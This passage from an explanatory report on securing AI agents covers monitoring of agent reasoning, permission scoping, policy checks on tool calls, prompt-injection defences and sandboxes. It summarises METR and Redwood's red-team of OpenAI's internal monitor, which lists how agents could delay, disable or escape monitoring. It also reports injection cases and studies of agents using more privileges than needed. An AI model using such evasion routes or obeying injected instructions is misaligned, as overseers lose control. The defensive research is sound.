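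The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. OpenAI monitors this text in its internal agents and considers such monitoring a practical way to catch misbehaviour that may not be visible in actions and final answers. In Anthropic's tests, a list of tool calls could not have shown that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized its target as real. But the reasoning can be wrong, as Claude Mythos 5's was, and a model may leave out whatever most influenced it. It makes sense to keep the reasoning, label it as the model's own text, and use tool results and outside records to establish what happened.

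### The privacy cost of full logs

A complete log of the invoice agent's work would contain suppliers' e-mails and bank details, and any customers' addresses the agent came across in the mailbox. It would gather material from several protected systems into one place for engineers and auditors to read. Stealing the log might be easier than breaking into the accounting database. The log would also show a good deal about how the office manager spends her day.

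The example entry reduces the risk by recording only identifiers and hashes for the e-mail and the invoice. The firm can keep the documents in a separate encrypted store, restrict who may open them and delete them sooner. Deleting them doesn't break the chain, because it never included the documents themselves. If a document's contents are short or predictable, someone could work them out by hashing likely values until one matched. The firm can prevent this by adding a random value before hashing, if it keeps the value secret and deletes it along with the document.

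But once an invoice is deleted, an investigator can no longer read the hidden line in it. If an agent pays the wrong account, the firm may not find out until the real supplier complains, perhaps a month or two later. The firm should keep the documents for at least that long.

### METR's audit of OpenAI's monitoring

Logs are useful while an agent is still working only if someone reads them, and busy agents produce more than people can read. OpenAI uses an AI model to review its internal agents' activity and flag suspicious cases for staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test of this system from 21 July to 11 August. The testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, had access to OpenAI's code, the monitor's prompts and about a dozen technical staff. They tried to estimate how much agent activity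 the system monitored and whether agents could disable or evade it.

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the same range and adds that it covers only traffic through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. The range excludes agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine. When the test began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

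"Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach the monitor, though errors, bugs or an overloaded system could still prevent that. METR estimated that 99.2 per cent of internal Codex traffic was eligible, but that roughly 10 per cent of this traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July. The monitor had been skipping the steps in which an agent condenses a long conversation. OpenAI's staff found the problem before the test and fixed it during the test.

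In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of its coding agents' traffic was outside monitoring. This doesn't directly contradict METR's figure, because it covers an earlier period and may define coverage differently. But readers of the March figure would have had little reason to expect that a tenth of the traffic could go unmonitored two months later. METR's figure is uncertain because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate it.

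The monitor ran when an agent returned control to its user, so an agent could have put off the check indefinitely by continuing to act. Bot Mutiny lists several other weaknesses:

- An agent could have kept hundreds of its recent actions, including the trick itself, from reaching the monitor.
- Two settings that the agent's side of the connection could control would have switched off monitoring for new agents, although the monitor might have caught the change.
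- Agents could probably have written inputs that made the monitor fail.
- Codex agents could in principle have escaped their sandbox and an automatic review of their actions, and then done anything their user could do.

The researchers could not check whether any agent had used the delaying method. They found that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2 per cent of requests and, with minor exceptions, received everything the agent had seen.

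All of this describes the system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. The company says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report and that the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the groups had no independent right to disclose what it removed.

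## How narrowly can an agent's permissions be drawn?

A token can record that the invoice agent may pay suppliers for the office manager, but someone first has to decide which payments it should cover. Installing a tool doesn't determine which payments are authorized. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the operations it has authority to perform. The bank's MCP server may offer a dozen tools, of which the invoice agent may need only one.

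### Four ways to grant access

Most firms grant access by role. An administrator lists what a bookkeeper may do, and everyone in that job gets all of those permissions. This is easy to run and audit.

Attribute-based access control allows or refuses each request based on facts about it, such as who is asking, what for and when. A rule might allow payments below £1,000 to suppliers on file. Such a rule can be much narrower than a role, but whoever writes it has to foresee which facts will matter.

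A firm can also issue a token, often called a capability, that covers only one object. The token that let a sub-agent read a single supplier statement is an example. Permissions drawn this way are very precise if the issuer knows which object the agent will need.

Task-based access gives the agent the permissions for one job and withdraws them when the job ends.

Roles suit agents badly because they grant more access than any one task needs. A bookkeeper's role, for example, covers everything a bookkeeper might do in a year. Firms accept this for employees because changing a person's access before every task would take too much staff time. With an agent, anyone who manages to inject an instruction can use the extra permissions at any hour.

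Requests in ordinary language make it even harder to tell in advance what the task will involve. "Sort out the Harlow Timber account" could mean reading a statement, chasing a credit note or paying three bills, and it may not be clear which until the agent has opened the mail. Zhou and Zhang note that different ways of reaching the same goal can also require different permissions. In their example, an agent can use either the organisation's own systems or a hosted service to prepare a report, and only the hosted service discloses the records to another company.

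### Calculating excess permission

Excess permission is what a firm grants an agent minus what the task needs. If *G* is the set of permissions granted and *N* the set needed, then:

excess = *G* \ *N*

missing = *N* \ *G*

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, gives each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. A simple count of permissions would treat reading an order the same as emptying a bank account. The table applies that scale to the bookkeeping agent on a night when it has to match and pay invoices. The weights are illustrative, and another firm might choose different ones.

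| Permission | Weight | Needed | Broad grant | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices mailbox | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Record payments in the accounts | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay suppliers on file | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E-mail people outside the firm | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read everyone else's mail | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Read customer records | 2 | No | Yes | No |
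| Read the payroll folder | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Pay accounts not on file | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Run shell commands | 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Total weight | | 8 | 24 | 10 |

The broad grant has an excess of 24 − 8 = 16, so two-thirds of its weight is unnecessary for the night's work. The narrow grant has an excess of 2. If the agent only has to match invoices with orders the next night, it needs a weight of 3, and the same narrow grant then has an excess of 7.

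Suppose a supplier stops attaching invoices and sends a download link instead. An agent with the narrow grant can't fetch the file, so the bill goes unpaid until someone notices, while an agent with the broad grant could probably fetch it with a shell command. Firms are reluctant to remove permissions that seem excessive because some of them are useful when something unusual happens.

The sum also does not account for dangerous combinations of permissions. Noyan cites the "lethal trifecta", the programmer Simon Willison's term for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. The narrow grant allows all three, because the agent can read orders and strangers' invoices and send e-mail. Removing the one spare permission, sending e-mail, would make leaks harder, but the agent could no longer ask a supplier about a wrong price.

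### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan tested whether software could infer the permissions a task needs from its wording. The dataset has 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments, and each task is labeled with which of 15 permissions it requires. The system first caps permissions by department, as a role would. A classifier then predicts the needed permissions from the task description, and a final set of rules forbids certain combinations. All this happens before the agent starts, so the agent never receives credentials for permissions it was denied.

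The classifier is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. All 15 permissions together have a weight of 31. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of that weight on average, while the ceiling and the classifier together removed 84.4%.

However, 23 of the 100 test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. A firm with forty such tasks a day would have about nine to fix by hand. The 84.4% figure also somewhat overstates the system's success because it includes permissions that the system was wrong to remove.

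In a comparison of the classifiers alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, withheld a necessary permission less often than the small model (in 11% of tasks, compared with 21%) but granted an unnecessary one more often (42%, compared with 23%). Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for enforcement should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach an average precision of 0.90, so that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions.

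The rules against combinations had no measurable effect while the small classifier was working. Noyan then removed the classifier to see how the rules would work as a backstop. They cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission in a forbidden pair and lost it because the department also had the other. Blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use both should avoid this, but Noyan has not tested it.

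A better classifier might not help much. About a third of the remaining weighted excess came from permission to read a database, because a single label covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan argues for splitting such permissions, which would mean more work for whoever maintains the list.

The experiment used only synthetic, legitimate tasks. An attacker who can influence the task description may get the classifier to grant more permissions, and nobody has measured how often that would work here. The furniture maker should give the classifier the office manager's request but not the text of incoming e-mails.

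### Hiding risky tools until someone authorizes them

A firm can also change which tools the agent sees as the work progresses. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, attach a contract to every tool. For the invoice agent, one might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay one invoice from a supplier on file",
  "preconditions": ["invoice_matched"],
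  "effects": ["invoice_paid"],
  "cost": 1,
  "risk": "high",
  "authorization": ["payment_confirmed"]
}
```

The preconditions are facts that must hold before the tool can run, and the effects are facts that become true after it runs. The risk level is low, medium or high. Reading is low-risk, while sending, deleting and paying are high-risk. The last field lists the facts that count as authorization.

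At each step the system does the following:

1. It compares the facts established so far with the goal, here `invoice_paid`.
2. It searches for the best chain of tools from the present state to the goal. Each tool adds its cost to the chain's score, plus a penalty for risk, and the lowest score wins.
3. It takes the tools that could run next on that chain and hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool that lacks its authorization.
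4. If no tool remains, it shows the lowest-risk tool that could supply the missing authorization, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool, it stops and asks for outside help.

If *F* is the set of tools that could run next, *s* the set of established facts and *A*(*t*) the authorization that tool *t* requires, the visible set is:

*V* = { *t* ∈ *F* : risk(*t*) is low, or *A*(*t*) ⊆ *s* }

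While the agent is reading an invoice, `pay_invoice` is not in its visible set of tools. A hidden instruction in the invoice can still cause the model to request a payment, but the harness rejects calls to any tool outside that set. The agent gets the payment tool only after `payment_confirmed` has been established.

Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools, and attacked 80 of the tasks with injected instructions. They used a scripted agent that obeyed every injection if the tool was visible. When all the tools were visible, every attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the tools useful for the next step, without regard to risk, let 25% of attacks through. Their method let none through and still completed every task. The attack success rates were the same, 25% and zero, with seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.

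The zero follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the harness withholds. The 25% is the 20 of 80 tasks into which the authors built a risky shortcut. The completion rate is more informative, but the authors wrote the tasks, the contracts and the attacks, so every legitimate task had a route that the system could find. When they set the risk penalty too low, the system blocked half of the tasks that required authorization.

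The contract's protection depends on who can establish the authorizing fact. In a test where injected text could forge that fact, the attack success rate returned to 25%. For the furniture maker, `payment_confirmed` could come from the office manager or from an accounting program that compares the invoice with the order. It should never come from the model's own reading of the invoice. The contract also does not stop the agent from entering the wrong amount once the payment tool is visible.

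### Routine and open-ended tasks

Contracts require someone to describe goals and facts in advance. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use attribute-based rules that are general enough to apply to any request. A language model answers five questions about each proposed tool call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
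- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments of the call?

Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision to allow or deny. The model receives only the user's request when it answers the first two questions, so text planted in an e-mail can't affect those answers.

Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 attacks against agents working on 157 user tasks. With Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, attacks succeeded 26.5% of the time without a defence and never with MetaPermit. However, MetaPermit also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 62.4% to 50.1%. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted most attacks without a defence. Adding MetaPermit lowered its attack success rate from 2.85% to 0.08% and its task completion rate from 62.8% to 53.9%. Ma and colleagues examined the few attacks still counted as successful and found that no malicious call had run.

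The averages hide a large difference between kinds of work. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that Qwen3-235B completed under attack.

| Kind of task | No defence | MetaPermit |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 65.2 | 77.1 |
| Travel | 54.4 | 69.6 |
| Banking | 70.6 | 65.0 |
| Workplace chat | 67.4 | 50.1 |
| Shopping | 45.1 | 9.3 |
| Daily life | 61.0 | 14.8 |
| GitHub | 69.1 | 19.2 |

With the defence, the agent did better in office work and travel but failed most of the tasks in the three open-ended groups (shopping, daily life and GitHub). Those groups include third-party instructions that the agent may legitimately need to follow. A rule that treats anything the user didn't ask for as untrusted will probably block many of those instructions too.

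Processing invoices is more routine, but not entirely. If the office manager writes "pay tonight's invoices", every amount comes from a supplier's document rather than her request. Without another trusted source for the amounts, such as the purchase orders, the system must either block good payments or trust the invoices.

Fixed rules did not make the decisions fully predictable either. When 50 queries were submitted 20 times each, MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of them, compared with 32% when a model decided directly. MetaPermit's verdicts on the other 58% were inconsistent because the model's answers to the five questions varied.

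### Agents use the access they have

Two experiments without any attacker suggest that agents sometimes use more access than they need, so excess permission matters even when no attacker gets in.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in eight areas, including banking and health care, with six tools in each. It compared the tools each agent called with the smallest set the request literally required. For instance, an agent asked for a bank balance might also fetch the transaction history and card details.

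On average, the models called 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as necessary. The wording of the requests made the most difference. Agents kept almost exactly to the tools they needed when requests were precise, but called about 2.7 times as many when the same requests were vague.

The researchers then tried five kinds of instruction in the prompt:

- An exact list of permitted tools worked best. The ratio fell to 0.96, and the agents still made 95% of the necessary calls.
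- Telling agents to ask for clarification reduced the ratio to 1.09, but they made only 74% of the necessary calls. The test counted a question as no call, so this probably understates how well it would work in a real conversation.
- Instructions to stay within scope or minimize access gave ratios of 1.18 to 1.42, with 86% to 89% of necessary calls made.
- Restating the user's intention first did not help. The ratio was 1.74, about the same as with no instruction.

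An exact list of permitted tools requires knowing beforehand which tools the task needs. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, the agents' excess calls rose roughly in proportion to the number added. A nearly exact list therefore protects much less than an exact one.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents justify each planned call and remove any they couldn't justify. This reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%, but the share of necessary calls fell from 94% to 89%. Having agents justify calls without removing any made matters slightly worse.

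Human judges considered 71% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted and 12% wanted. For vague requests, the wanted share was 16%, so strict limits would also remove some help that people like. The benchmark checked only which tools agents chose, not whether they would have completed the task.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents choose between low-privilege and high-privilege tools. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three tools of each kind, and any of the six could do the job. The low-privilege tools returned temporary faults such as connection errors. The researchers counted how often an agent turned to a high-privilege tool before it had tried all three low-privilege ones.

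Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failure made this choice more common even for GPT-5.2, which chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one modest tool failed, and in 35 after two failed. The laboratory agents that broke into outside systems had also often met obstacles, though those cases were far more serious.

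Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably make them choose excessive privileges less often. It greatly reduced harmful behaviour in two small models, but in one of them the rate of choosing excessive privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models to use only the privileges they need worked better and lowered the rate to 27.0% in Qwen3-8B, with little loss on general tests.

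An easier remedy is to state each tool's privilege in its description. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that, in tests of eight models on the same scenarios, this reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. However, most models still escalated after trying the standard tools first.

Both studies used simulated tools. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the less powerful tools were sufficient for every task, so a firm could have removed the more powerful ones. A real firm seldom knows whether its less powerful tools are sufficient, but it could start with them and add a more powerful one only when logs show that a task failed because the agent lacked it.

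### Rules that users write

The furniture maker has no security department, so the office manager may have to set the limits herself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without a software background could do this. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third wrote standing rules that set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

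The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer. Completion of the required actions remained high in all three groups. The rules reduced interruptions from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working. They then approved much of what it proposed. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

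The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan can't say which feature caused the result. The day was also scripted, and nobody's own money was at stake. Still, the office manager would probably do better with a few firm "never" rules, such as no payments to new accounts, than with everything set to "ask".

Such rules also depend on correct labels for the tools. Yan built a program that used a language model to label tools by their consequences. On 100 unfamiliar tools, its full set of action labels matched the human labels 69% of the time. If the program labels a tool that deletes files as one that only reads them, the rule on deletion won't apply.

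Users also need to be able to edit or revoke permissions they have already granted. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few research systems allowed this. Most commercial agents did allow it.

### Access through an app or through its screen

One way an agent can reach a phone app is through functions that the app's developer publishes for assistants to call, using systems such as Apple's App Intents or Android's AppFunctions. A bank could offer a function that only pays saved payees, set a lower maximum for those payments, and ask for a fingerprint. But the agent can do only what the developer has chosen to offer, and some developers may offer nothing.

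The agent can also work through the screen, reading what the app displays and simulating taps. On Android it may use the accessibility functions, which exist so that screen readers and similar aids can operate other apps for people with disabilities. This works with most apps without any help from their developers, but it gives the agent very broad access. An agent that can press "pay" can also press "add payee" and read a private message that appears while it is working. The bank may be unable to distinguish the agent's taps from the customer's, much as it couldn't distinguish the invoice agent from the office manager whose login it used.

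Zhou and Zhang describe attempts to set narrower limits at this level. VeriSafe Agent checks expected screen changes against logical rules, and CSAgent uses an operating system service to apply policies that depend on the user's intention. Such methods need an accurate model of each app or a correct reading of the situation, so a redesigned payment page could cause errors.

The choice between the two routes led to a public dispute in China. In December 2025 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant operated other companies' apps through the screen, using a system permission that ordinary apps can't obtain. Some users soon had trouble logging in to Tencent's WeChat, and ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating that app. Within days ByteDance also restricted the assistant's use in banking and payment apps and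 some games.

ByteDance argued that users had authorized the assistant to act for them. The dispute is over whether the app's operator must also agree. Operators have real security reasons to object, because fraud checks may rely on telling a customer from a program, and a chat window also shows messages from people who haven't consented. They also have commercial reasons, because a customer who shops through a rival's assistant sees fewer of their advertisements and recommendations.

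Functions that an app publishes for agents allow much narrower permissions than screen control, but they also let the app's owner decide which assistants its customers may use. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its own Qwen assistant to its Taobao shopping service and to Alipay, which its affiliate runs.

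## What can check a tool call before it runs and contain it while it runs?

Permissions determine what kinds of action an agent may take, but not whether a particular action is right. The furniture maker's agent needs permission to pay invoices, and that permission also lets it pay the wrong account. A firm can reduce this risk by checking each tool call against a policy. It can also run the agent's programs in a sandbox to limit the damage if a bad call gets through.

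### One payment through a policy check

Suppose a forged e-mail, apparently from Harlow Timber, says that the supplier has changed banks and asks for invoice 2291 to go to a new account. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so in this version of the example the payment tool takes the account as an argument. The model believes the e-mail and returns this call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
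  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
    "supplier": "Harlow Timber",
    "invoice": "2291",
    "amount": 480.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "account": "ending 0327"
  },
  "call_id": "call_0418"
}
```

The harness sends the call to the policy check, which goes through five steps:

1. Identity. The token is valid and names both the invoice agent and the office manager.
2. Tool. The agent's permission scope includes `pay_invoice`.
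3. Arguments. The amount matches the purchase order, but the supplier record gives an account ending 7714.
4. Earlier calls. The agent has not already paid this invoice. It read an outside e-mail two minutes ago, and the new account number appears nowhere else in its history.
5. Decision. An honest change of bank would look the same so far, so the check neither allows nor blocks the payment but holds it until someone confirms the new account.

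The history of calls also matters because calls that look harmless individually can be harmful together, such as reading a customer file and then e-mailing an outsider. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems that record an agent's calls as a graph and search it for forbidden patterns. Other systems enforce budgets across a session, which would stop an agent from making forty payments that are each just below the limit for a single payment.

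A decision can also go out of date. If the payment service looked up Harlow Timber's account again after the check, someone could have changed the record in between. The service should use exactly the account the check approved.

### How researchers measure policy checks

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It simulates office, banking, travel and chat applications and includes 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads.

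The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Researchers also measure the share of user tasks that the agent completes, with and without an attack. They need both measures because a check that blocked every call would stop every attack but also every user task.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is ordinary code. One for the invoice agent might be:

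```
allow pay_invoice if
    amount  == purchase_order(invoice).amount
    account == supplier_record(supplier).account
    invoice not in paid_invoices
otherwise hold
```

The rule always gives the same result for the same facts, and no wording in an e-mail can change that result. It can stop a payment because the account is wrong, even if the forgery goes undetected. But a strict rule can also stop legitimate payments.

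*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway with a strict list of permitted payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered task completion from 100% to 80% when there was no attack. Both models already resisted the attacks without a gateway, so on this test the gateway mostly did harm, though the test had only 20 cases per condition. A list this strict would also block the furniture maker's first payment to each new supplier.

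Cruder rules can reduce task completion more. *CT0* (2026) used a fixed text-pattern filter on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two attacks each. With the filter, successful attacks fell from 16 of 64 to zero, but the number of attacked tasks the agent completed also fell, from 42 of 64 to 18.

Progent, another system, reduces the work of writing rules by having a language model derive them from the user's request. Ordinary code then enforces the rules reliably, including any that the model derived badly.

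### A second model as judge

A firm can instead have a second model check whether the proposed call serves the office manager's request. This model might recognize a change of bank details by e-mail as a common fraud even if nobody had written a rule about it.

Model-based guards vary a good deal. *CT0* also tested two of them on the same tasks. One reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 of the 32 tasks that had no attack, down from 23. The other reduced successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 of those 32 tasks.

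Detectors, a related defence, look for planted instructions in text before the agent reads it, but often mistake ordinary text for an attack. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector called PIGuard stopped every standard attack on an agent running DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

A judge has to read at least some of the suspicious material, so an attacker can write text meant to persuade it too. Attackers who keep revising their text have defeated many model-based defences. As precautions, *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge no tools and refused the call if the judge failed to give a readable answer. It also told the judge where each value came from, for example from a file and not from the user, instead of labelling the value "untrusted", because a model tends to treat that label as a verdict.

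### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. An integrity label records whether a value came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label records how sensitive it is. When software combines two values, the result takes the more cautious label of each kind:

trust(*x* with *y*) = min(trust(*x*), trust(*y*))

sensitivity(*x* with *y*) = max(sensitivity(*x*), sensitivity(*y*))

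The system requires a trusted source only for values that control an action, such as the recipient of a message, the account for a payment or the command that a shell will run. Other values can include untrusted material, because a summary of an e-mail, for example, has to contain material from the e-mail. A separate rule requires the recipient to have clearance for any sensitive data in the message.

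In the example, the account number ending 0327 came from an outside e-mail, so the system won't send a payment to that account. The system doesn't check whether the e-mail looks genuine, and it would also block a legitimate change of bank until a trusted source confirmed it.

Values are hard to trace through a language model. The model reads the office manager's request and the forged e-mail together, and nobody can say precisely which of them a given word in its output depends on. If the system labels everything after the first outside e-mail as untrusted, it will stop nearly every later action. If it matches values instead, as Hempel and colleagues do, it can miss a value that the agent has rewritten.

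### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, largely avoids this difficulty by having the model plan before anyone opens the mail. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its two models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a short program. For the invoice, the program might be:

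```python
mail    = read_invoice_mail("Harlow Timber")
details = quarantined_model("Find the invoice number and account", mail)
order   = purchase_order(details.number)
pay_invoice("Harlow Timber", details.number, order.amount, details.account)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. The contents of the e-mail go into a variable that the privileged model never sees. The second line passes them to a quarantined model, which can extract information but has no tools. The interpreter records the sources of every value, and before each tool call it uses those records to check the call against a security policy.

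A hidden instruction to forward the payroll would fail here because the program contains no line that forwards anything. Outside text can affect which branch of an existing program runs, but it can't add a step. It can still change the data that goes into a step, and in this program the forged account reaches the last line, where the policy has to block it. If the program had taken the account from the supplier record, the payment would have gone to the right account whatever the e-mail said.

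When Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4.1, it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. They ran it with its policies on and nobody available to approve a blocked call, which probably explains part of the loss. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of the attacks with comparable task performance.

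Planning first also works poorly for open-ended requests, such as "sort out the Harlow Timber account". *SPA* (2026), which tests another system that plans first, reports that when runs stop early, common reasons are that the data rules reject a step or that the software can't match a planned step to a real tool. CaMeL's developers reported that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an ordinary agent.

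CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. One agent may handle a supplier's text safely as data, then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can change what the second agent does even when each agent uses CaMeL correctly. Their remedy sends instructions and outside data through separate channels. In their tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered the average success rate only slightly, but they closed a gap that an attacker could have targeted.

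### Holding a call while the agent continues

KAIROS, a system by Hempel and colleagues, combines origin tracking with a judge. It checks the file changes and network requests that leave an isolated environment, whether a tool call or a script caused them. It first refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases an action if the values that control it came from trusted sources and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. It holds everything else for the judge.

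While an action is on hold, the agent can often keep working. File changes go into a temporary copy, and an outgoing request waits while the agent receives a stand-in reply. Some attacks can be recognized only at this stage. In one example, the agent follows an outside guide and installs a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of a program. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, but when this one runs, it tries to send a private key to an outsider. KAIROS blocks that request, and the judge then discards the script too, before it reaches the real project.

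Holding a call isn't always possible, because an agent that requests a web page needs the actual page to continue. Holding calls also causes problems in long jobs. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, the agent kept 90% of its usual task completion when it had to continue past one held action, but only 62% when it had to continue past two or more.

### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

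Hempel and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo under the same conditions. The table gives their results, in per cent, for an agent running GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| Detector model | 9.5 | 40.1 | 24.0 |
| Progent (rules derived by a model) | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
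| CaMeL (information-flow control) | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| KAIROS (origin tracking and a judge) | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 |

To see what the judge contributed, the researchers removed it and refused every action that KAIROS would have held. The attack success rate did not change measurably, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. Origin tracking therefore provided the security, and the judge allowed legitimate work that the rules alone would not have permitted.

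These results come from the developers' own tests, which ran each configuration only once. The benchmark also uses simulated tools, so KAIROS received named tool calls, which are easier to interpret than the raw file and network traffic it would receive in use. Results for the same defence also vary between studies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks against Progent on AgentDojo, while Hempel and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 11.5%.

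GPT-4.1 is also an old model. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests because leading models already resist the benchmark's standard attacks without any defence, so a defence has nothing left to improve.

Attacks on the models can still succeed. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) took attack goals from AgentDojo but used different attack methods, which succeeded 50.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-5.5. With enforcement outside the model, the combined rate for GPT-5.5 and a Claude Haiku model was 2.5%, but the rate for Grok-4 was still 47.3%, which the study treats as an anomaly.

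*AutoDojo* has a language model rewrite each attack to get past a particular defence. Rewriting raised the attack success rate against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the PIGuard detector from zero to 8.2%. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, such attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against KAIROS, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that still worked were in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge took the document's instructions as the user's own.

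Vague requests generally make attacks easier. For example, "do whatever the supplier's e-mail asks" is a riskier request than "pay invoice 2291 to the account on file". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, 66.7% of attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the user left the choice of action open, compared with 13.9% when the user specified everything.

### Sandboxes

A policy check on tool calls can't always determine everything a script will do before approving it. A sandbox still limits the script's access to files and networks as it runs, and can also limit which other processes the script starts or affects.

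Suppose the invoice agent writes a small program to extract figures from attached invoices. The program needs no internet access. In the format that Microsoft used for its Windows sandbox in June 2026, the main limits would look like this:

```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Invoices"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\AgentWork"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 30000
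}
```

Even if a malicious invoice took control of this program, the program could not read the payroll folder or send anything out directly. It could still write false figures into the work folder, and the agent might then use them.

Microsoft introduced this sandbox, Microsoft Execution Containers or MXC, in *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). A developer lists the resources an agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. MXC reached general release on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). It offers different degrees of separation:

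- A process container limits a single program and its access to files and networks. It is the lightest option and suits short pieces of code that a model has written.
- A session container gives the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, so it can work for hours without access to what the user is typing or copying.
- A Linux container does a similar job for agents that need Linux tools.
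- A micro-VM runs the agent in a small virtual machine that the hardware helps to isolate. It is meant for the riskiest work and is still experimental.

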